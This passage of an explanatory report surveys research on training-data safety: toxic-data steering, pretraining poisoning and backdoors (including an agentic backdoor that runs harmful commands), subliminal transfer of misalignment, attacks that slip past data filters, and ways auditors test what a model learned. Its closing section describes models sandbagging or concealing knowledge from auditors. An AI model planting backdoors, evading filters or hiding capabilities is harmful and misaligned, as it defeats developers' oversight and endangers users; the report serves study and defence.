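| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent under heavier steering. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

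The effect also depends on how a developer corrects the model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced ToxiGen toxicity to 27 for the 4chan model, compared with 39 for the clean one. Training on example conversations left the two models at 38 and 39 respectively. With strong steering, automated jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

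Li and colleagues' claim that their results give a "definitive answer" in favour of including toxic data is too strong for a study of such small models, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Toxicity under steering rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, and the researchers advise developers to find the right share by experiment. No one seems to have directly replicated the study in 2026, although Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which post-training improved the model that had seen extra text about misaligned AI.

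The finding is also less useful for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering, and the 4chan model was considerably more toxic without it. The Apertus team's decision to filter toxic text is therefore easier to justify than the same decision by a company that hosts its own model.

The finding also does not mean that developers should leave weapons research in their data so that models learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made refusal training work better, and they explain why the two cases may differ. Their model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text often consists of ordinary words used in a hostile way, so a model needs examples to learn the difference.

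For image generators, the benefits of filtering can also fade later. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that removing unsafe images from pretraining data caused no systematic loss of quality. Models pretrained without any unsafe images still produced them, at a rate of 9.6% in one version of the experiment and 23.1% in another, apparently by combining harmless things they had learned. Fine-tuning the models on only safe images then raised the rate in every condition.

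## Poisoned documents and hidden traits that content filters miss

Content filters check the text itself for material such as virology, abuse or stories that openly teach a model how an AI behaves. Two findings from 2025 show the limits of this approach. A few hundred planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, and a model can acquire another model's traits from text that shows no sign of them. Developers therefore have a safety reason to care where a document came from as well as what it contains.

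### 250 planted documents

Anyone can put text on the web, so anyone can try to influence a model that trains on it. Researchers call this data poisoning. One possible aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

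The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. In each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

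The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of its output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

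The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data. In one fine-tuning test, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. A plausible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger.

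Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. No public study seems to have repeated the pretraining experiment above 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not show that an attacker could get 250 documents past a developer's filters. A quality filter would probably remove a lot of gibberish.

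### One document in 4 million

In a corpus of 1 billion documents, 250 poisoned documents are 1 in 4 million. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, like the classifier in the first section's example, would remove about 237 of them, along with 10 million harmless documents.

The 13 documents left would be far too few to create the backdoor in this study. Even 60% recall would leave only 100. But the attacker can plant more documents. At 95% recall, planting 5,000 would leave 250 in the corpus, and at 99.9% recall, the attacker would have to plant 250,000 to leave that many. High recall therefore makes an attack take more work but doesn't rule it out. A filter for weapons knowledge has more room for error, since a model may learn little from the documents the filter misses.

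Random sampling could hardly measure what share of poisoned documents a filter catches, because people would have to read about 40 million documents to find ten poisoned ones. Developers also can't train a classifier to detect something they can't describe. A poisoned document need not contain anything hazardous, toxic or illegal, so developers' existing filters may catch almost none of them.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary filters in a simulation. They placed biased claims in the parts of web pages where the public can post, then ran the pages through text extraction and the filters used for an open dataset. Of the pages whose planted text survived extraction, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The difference was not significant. The filters removed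 most of the pages because of their general quality rather than the planted text. Rewriting the text with an AI model, as some developers do, removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

### Whether poison survives post-training

Post-training may undo the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test realistic post-training.

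Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. It would be reassuring if this trend continued in larger models.

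In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that made a software agent run a harmful command, and the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. The share of test prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13% with 600 million parameters to 93% with 4 billion. A different kind of trigger worked on only about 10% of prompts, even in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

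Most of these results came from poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model's backdoor still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, which is roughly the number of tokens in those documents.

The type of poisoned behaviour may explain the disagreement over whether safety training removes it. A general preference for Citroën affects many answers, so ordinary post-training has many chances to change it. But a backdoor stays inactive throughout clean post-training if its trigger never appears. The claim that safety training will remove poison is therefore reasonable for general biases but weak for hidden triggers.

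### Owls in number sequences

Poisoning requires somebody to plant the text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through its output without anyone intending it. They prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not in a strict number format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student's preference for owls increased substantially, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

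The effect also occurred with other animals and trees, and with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. A misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. A student trained on the filtered reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

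The researchers checked several other explanations:

- Training on numbers might itself change a model's favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, and it did not show the increase.
- Numbers with bad associations, such as 666, might carry the misalignment. They removed such numbers and the student still became misaligned.
- The filter might have missed references to the trait. They searched the data with AI classifiers and read many examples themselves, but could not reliably detect the trait.
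- The numbers might have a meaning that any model could learn. Data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, so the signal seems to be specific to the model.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other. The researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that both models start at θ₀ and that further training moves the teacher by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one step to reduce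 the squared difference, that step is:

s = ηJᵀJδ

Here η is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is:

δ · s = η‖Jδ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because their outputs then also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

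The researchers saw the same effect in a small image classifier. A student model learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs, even though it was trained on no images of digits and none of the outputs that stand for digits.

The theorem does not guarantee that a student will acquire any particular trait, because a small move towards the teacher's parameters may not noticeably change the student's behaviour. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher was given a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the data, the effect almost disappeared.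 Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

### How fragile the effect is

*Nature* published the subliminal learning study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals are simple traits and that more complex traits need further study.

Later work suggests that the original effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. Blank and colleagues also found that it vanished with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with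 no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

These results make it less likely that a developer would pass on a trait by accident when it trains all of a model's parameters. But they come from small open models, and Nief and colleagues note that they could not examine the GPT experiments in the same way because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The need for a shared starting model also offers less protection than it first seemed to. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea into a deliberate attack that works between different model families. The student models developed a hidden preference for a target such as the United Kingdom. None of 11 defences that filtered or rewrote the data reliably stopped the attack. Even when told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, an AI filter flagged less than 6%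 of the poisoned examples. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 named the UK in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourites, about as often as without the filtering.

The effect was generally stronger in larger student models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoor, it depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples, so mixing in clean data would weaken it. The poisoned data was also used for fine-tuning, and developers can control fine-tuning data more tightly than web data. In most tests, every example was poisoned.

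Selecting existing data can have a similar effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how a dataset can carry signals that no single example reveals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden traits in preference data chosen this way transfer to different student models. A filter that examines one document at a time is poorly suited to finding such signals, even if its recall for visible content is high.

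### What records of origin can prevent

Subliminal learning undermines the first premise of the filtering argument, because the documents may contain no harmful content for a filter to find. A developer can still ask who or what produced the text. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on securing AI data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The best practices it lists include provenance tracking and digital signatures (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

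Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. Developers can run these checks without knowing what the poison looks like. But the checks would remove many honest contributions and miss an attacker who owns a website or posts through a trusted account.

Signatures help against tampering in storage because they can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the text was sound to begin with.

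Provenance records are most useful for synthetic data, because the developer usually knows which model wrote it. If OpenAI discovered a hidden trait in one of the earlier GPT models whose output it used for GPT-6 Astra, good records would let it find that output and exclude it from the next model's training data. They would also show which teacher and student models share a starting model. But knowing which model wrote a text does not reveal that model's traits, and a developer that trusts a flawed teacher would have no reason to exclude its output.

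*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an unknown trait. The researchers fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, then look for the change that is most consistent across the copies. That change should be the teacher's trait, because the skills the copies learn vary with the dataset. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for. To use it, a developer has to know which datasets came from the same teacher.

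Records can also help after something goes wrong. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the dataset responsible for its answers, so that developers could trace a bad behaviour and make the model refuse requests linked to that dataset. A label for a particular supplier would narrow the search much more than a label for all of Common Crawl.

Unlabelled AI text on the web is harder to trace, and some got into the training data of Apertus 1.5, even though that data is well documented. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. In their audits, direct questioning raised suspicions about every model with a simple hidden preference, but also about 30% of clean models. It worked much less well when the preference had a trigger.

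Licensing can make it harder to poison training data, which is a better safety argument for it than permission alone, but the protection depends on the source. A stranger would struggle to plant text in a publisher's edited archive. Google's licence for Reddit posts offers no such protection, because anyone can post on Reddit.

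## Books extracted from Llama, and tests of whether a text was used in training

Most developers keep their provenance records private. Outsiders have sometimes gained access to training data in other ways, such as through court discovery, as with Anthropic, or published datasets, as with Apertus and LAION-5B. Otherwise, they have to infer what a model was trained on from the finished model. Researchers have become fairly good at showing that a model learned from a particular book, but they have no comparable way to show that it didn't.

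### How much of a book a model memorises

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta had used to train its Llama models and that Anthropic's co-founder also downloaded. The researchers picked half the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

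They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They did not have to generate any text, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They fed it the real passage, read off the probability of each correct token, and multiplied:

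p = P(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5%. To reproduce a passage half the time, a model must give the correct tokens a probability of about 98.6% on average. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that, so a high probability for a long passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the model's training data.

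The table covers two books and shows how much of each book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
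| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025) made the study known for a figure slightly lower than 43.26%. Neither figure means that the model recites two-fifths of the book on request, because anyone using this method would already need half the book to supply the prompts.

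The researchers also tried a more practical method, using a short program that fed the model's own output back to it. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole book. Its text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The program had to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped generating text.

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, and even by that lenient standard Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less than 2% of most of the books. Across random passages from Books3, it had memorised about 0.6%. Mark Lemley, one of the researchers, told Understanding AI that he had expected copying "on the order of one or two percent" and that the variation surprised him. Defendants in copyright cases like to cite averages, but a model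 with an average of 0.6% could still have memorised all of *1984*.

Models of similar size also differ. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size, and larger models more than smaller ones. All these figures are lower bounds. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the share of the book they could extract rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

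Cooper and colleagues checked that their method did not mistake good guesses for memory by running it in two cases where memorisation should have been impossible. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced nothing from one of the test books except widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. The second case was Llama 3.1 on a novel published after the model's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model's probability of producing each passage was at least a trillion times smaller than the 0.1% threshold.

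A follow-up study, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), found that people can sometimes extract large amounts of copyrighted text from commercial models too.

These results don't consistently favour either side in copyright cases. If a model contains most of a novel, a court might treat the model as a copy, and every download of its parameters as another. But authors who sue as a class need claims in common, and a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

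### Membership inference

Most training text leaves a much fainter trace in a model than *Harry Potter* does. Membership inference is a statistical test for such traces. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues defined the basic problem: given a record and the ability to query a model, decide whether the record was in its training data. They were concerned about privacy. One of their datasets held hospital records, and finding out that someone's record is in such a dataset reveals that the person was a patient.

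A simple test of a language model scores a text by how well the model predicts it:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the text's n tokens

The tester calls a text a member of the training data if its score is above a chosen threshold, and a non-member otherwise. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this test is weak because some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard. A model may predict a standard privacy notice well without having seen that copy, and predict an unusual poem badly even after training on it.

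The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the test identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Raising the threshold lowers both. The false-positive rate matters most when the test is used to accuse a developer of training on a text. If a newspaper tested 10,000 articles that the developer never used, a false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 500 of them, and a rate of 0.1% about 10. Researchers therefore measure a test's true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

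Many papers instead report the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A test with a good AUC can still be useless for accusations if it finds hardly any members at a low false-positive rate.

### Tests that detected dates

Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for several early tests on large language models. To calculate an AUC, they needed some texts that a model had trained on (members) and some that it hadn't (non-members), but developers seldom disclose either. A common solution was to choose texts by date. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

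But pages from different periods differ in more than membership. Anyone can tell that an article about a referendum in February 2023 is new without consulting a model. A test could therefore score well by recognising newer subjects, names and phrases. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that earlier work had found that most of the apparent success disappeared when members and non-members came from the same distribution.

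Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and length, and by date and quality where they could. They also discarded non-members that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. To check the matching, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone. Its AUC stayed within 0.02 of 0.5, which is chance, for every type of text.

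Without the matching, individual tests' results changed by up to 0.42, in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, for example, one test's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A badly matched benchmark can therefore make a test look worse as well as better.

### Stronger tests on larger models

The poor results under fair conditions might have meant only that the tests were too simple. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, to learn how well a model predicts that text in each case. The score compares the two explanations for what the target model does:

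Λ(x) = P(observed loss | trained on x) / P(observed loss | not trained on x)

This corrects for texts that are easy or hard for every model to predict, but it takes an enormous amount of compute. The researchers trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. In normal training, where a model sees each document once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

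Half of the texts in these experiments had been used in training. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. That is clearly better than chance, but a court would probably not accept a test that is wrong for 29% of its top-rated texts.

The test worked better after repeated training on the same data, with its AUC rising from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Deduplication therefore probably makes training data harder to detect.

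The tests are still unreliable on larger models. Shi and colleagues ran 18 of them on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best two each had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest of the 18, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The tests' performance improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

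The exception was purpose-made mathematics data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers often use as a benchmark, the five best methods averaged an AUC of 0.97 for the largest model. On scientific papers, the tests did no better than guessing. Membership inference may therefore help show whether a developer trained on a benchmark, but it is much less useful for showing whether a developer trained on a virology paper.

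### The unknown false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues make a more basic objection that would apply even to better tests. To prove that a developer used an article, its publisher must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the article out. In a laboratory, researchers can train models without the article and see how they behave. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for one of its models, because outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the training method. Even with both, retraining a large model would cost too much. The publisher therefore cannot know the test's false-positive rate for that article.

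Testing the model on other articles shows only how it treats those articles, which may be easier or harder than the disputed one. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a membership test might be challenged in court. An auditor shows a judge that the test identifies certain records as training data. The developer then runs the same test on very similar records that it did not use in training, and the test flags many of those too.

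Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A tester might compare a model's predictions for the published book with its predictions for the same text with the other name. The model would assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" even if the developer had removed every copy of the book from the training data, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles are full of the name. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel doesn't prove that it was trained on the novel.

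The objection is convincing when membership inference is used as evidence about a single ordinary text. But even a weak signal from it can help a court decide which books to ask a developer about.

### Planted texts, whole datasets and long quotations

A publisher can obtain a known false-positive rate by planting something random before a developer collects the page. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later it asks how well a model predicts that number compared with the other numbers it could have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the model cannot depend on which number the newspaper happened to choose, so the real one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With N possible numbers:

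false-positive rate ≤ k / N, if the newspaper makes an accusation only when the real number ranks in the top k

If the test requires the real number to rank among the best 10 million of the billion possibilities, its false-positive rate is at most 1%. The number must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding such a string in the page's code, but a developer's text extraction might remove it. A model may also learn too little from a string that appears only once in its training data. The method can't help authors whose books are already in circulation.

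A watermark spreads the random choice through the text. A publisher that writes with an AI model can make the model use words from a secret list slightly more often, then check whether another company's model does the same. Earlier work found that this can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but no single publisher supplies close to that share of a frontier model's corpus.

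Tests on whole datasets combine many weak signals. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed that a publisher could compare a model's predictions for published articles with its predictions for unreleased drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article is usually better written than its drafts, and that other websites quote only the published version. Either difference could make the model predict the published version better, even if the developer never crawled the publisher's site.

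Random numbers avoid both problems. If a newspaper planted a different one in each of 1,000 articles, about 500 should rank in the better half of the possible numbers by chance. One number in that half would prove little by itself, but if 600 did rank there, the probability of a result at least that extreme would be less than one in a billion, provided the numbers were independent.

Verbatim extraction is the only one of these remedies that works for text already published without any preparation. It assumes that a model would almost never produce a long, distinctive passage it hadn't seen, so the passage's length is crucial to the test's reliability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 with Wikipedia passages from its training data and others written after the data ended. When the model had to supply 10 tokens, it completed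 7.54% of the training passages correctly, but they estimated a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study for lacking a control experiment to show how often its matches would arise without memorisation. The study counted matches as short as five words, and its prompts included plot summaries of the target passages.

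The Wikipedia comparison separates the two groups by date, the flaw that undermined the early membership tests. The problem is reduced because the periods are adjacent, and for books the researchers chose a newer work by the same author. They acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the compared texts match. Imperfect matching is a serious concern for short passages but less so for long ones, where the differences in probability can be many orders of magnitude.

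Extraction also shows which text a model has learned, but not where the developer got it. Phi 4 reproduced the Bible verses in a copyrighted book, although it had not been trained on that book. If a model reproduces a novel's most famous paragraph, the novelist would need more extracted text, or other evidence, to show that the developer had copied the novel.

### Proof of training data

All these methods treat the developer as an opponent. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe its account could instead help them check it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for doing so:

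1. The developer commits in advance to the random seed and to the order in which the model will see the data, so that it can't change them later to fit a false account.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals. Developers usually do this anyway.
3. It gives a trusted verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints. It also retrains a few segments itself, to see whether it arrives at nearly the same parameters. An exact match is impossible because computer hardware introduces small random differences.

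Without the commitment in step 1, a dishonest developer could falsely claim that a starting point already close to the finished model was random, then present a short, harmless training run as all of the model's training.

One of the tests that need little compute checks for a temporary effect of training. A language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and then the advantage fades. If a developer claims to have used documents that it skipped, this temporary improvement will be missing. A developer hiding weapons research would instead train on documents and leave them off its list, so the verifier would probably have to rely more on retraining.

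The procedure can add as little as 1.3% to the computing power a training run uses. Repeating whole runs would take far too much, since a government that did it for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Choi and colleagues focus on large deceptions and accept that, with this saving, the verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. But those few documents may be the ones that matter for safety. In the first section's worked example, only 1 document in 10,000 was hazardous, and 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor in the poisoning experiments. A developer that lied only about such documents might well pass the check.

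Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the verifier sees the developer's data and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, would use a similar procedure to check that a developer had not first trained on a private collection. It acknowledges that companies may be reluctant to hand over the necessary records.

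Cryptography could remove the need to trust the verifier with secrets. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a developer can prove it ran each training step on data it had committed to. Generating the proofs is slow. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take roughly two to four days. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. But the system in that paper covers only the fine-tuning of a small addition to the model, so it cannot show what the model learned in pretraining.

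Research from late 2026 has not yet produced checks that are thorough and take little work. *SciCheck* (2026) takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, even for models with only 300,000 parameters. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims for checks that take substantially less work than a full rerun, though the work would still grow in proportion to the length of training. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a trial on a frontier model.

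### Why removal is harder to show than use

One long quotation can show that a model learned from a book, but failed attempts to extract text can't rule it out, no matter how many are made. For example, in a 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on the novel *Killer Instinct*, which was in its training data, and found effectively no sign of it.

The problem is worse for a whole category of text, such as virology. OLMo 2 reproduced only 0.74% of the 50-token Wikipedia passages known to be in its training data. If an outsider tried one 50-token passage from each of 100 virology papers, and the developer had used all 100, the outsider would find nothing about 48% of the time at the same rate (0.9926¹⁰⁰). If the developer had filtered out most of the papers and missed a few, the outsider would almost certainly find nothing, and so could not measure the filter's recall. Membership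 inference would not help much either, because it did no better than guessing on scientific papers.

Proof of training data comes closest to solving this problem, because a verifier who knew the complete corpus could search it for virology. The search would still need a classifier, which would make the same kinds of error as the developer's own filter. If the developer had used synthetic data, the verifier might also have to find out what the model that generated it had learned.

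Knowledge tests such as WMDP give indirect evidence about filtering. A score far above guessing suggests that any filter failed to keep the knowledge out, unless the model could guess the answers from the wording of the questions. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the subject or may be refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did on questions about biological threats. On multiple-choice tests, an auditor can sometimes avoid refusals by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each answer, but companies that host their models may not reveal these probabilities.

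Later training can also suppress knowledge without removing it, as EleutherAI's circuit breaking did. A model might even conceal knowledge, because its developer trained it to or because it recognised the test. Choi and colleagues warn that auditors who can only query a model may miss hidden capabilities. Crude concealment might produce a score well below the 25% expected from guessing, but a model that deliberately guessed at random would be indistinguishable from one that lacked the knowledge.

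An auditor can learn more by fine-tuning the model on the subject and measuring how quickly its score recovers. Fast recovery suggests that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning. EleutherAI saw fast recovery after circuit breaking but not after filtering. Outsiders can run this test on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but without a version trained on unfiltered data for comparison, they have to judge what counts as fast. They would need the developer's permission to test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 this way.
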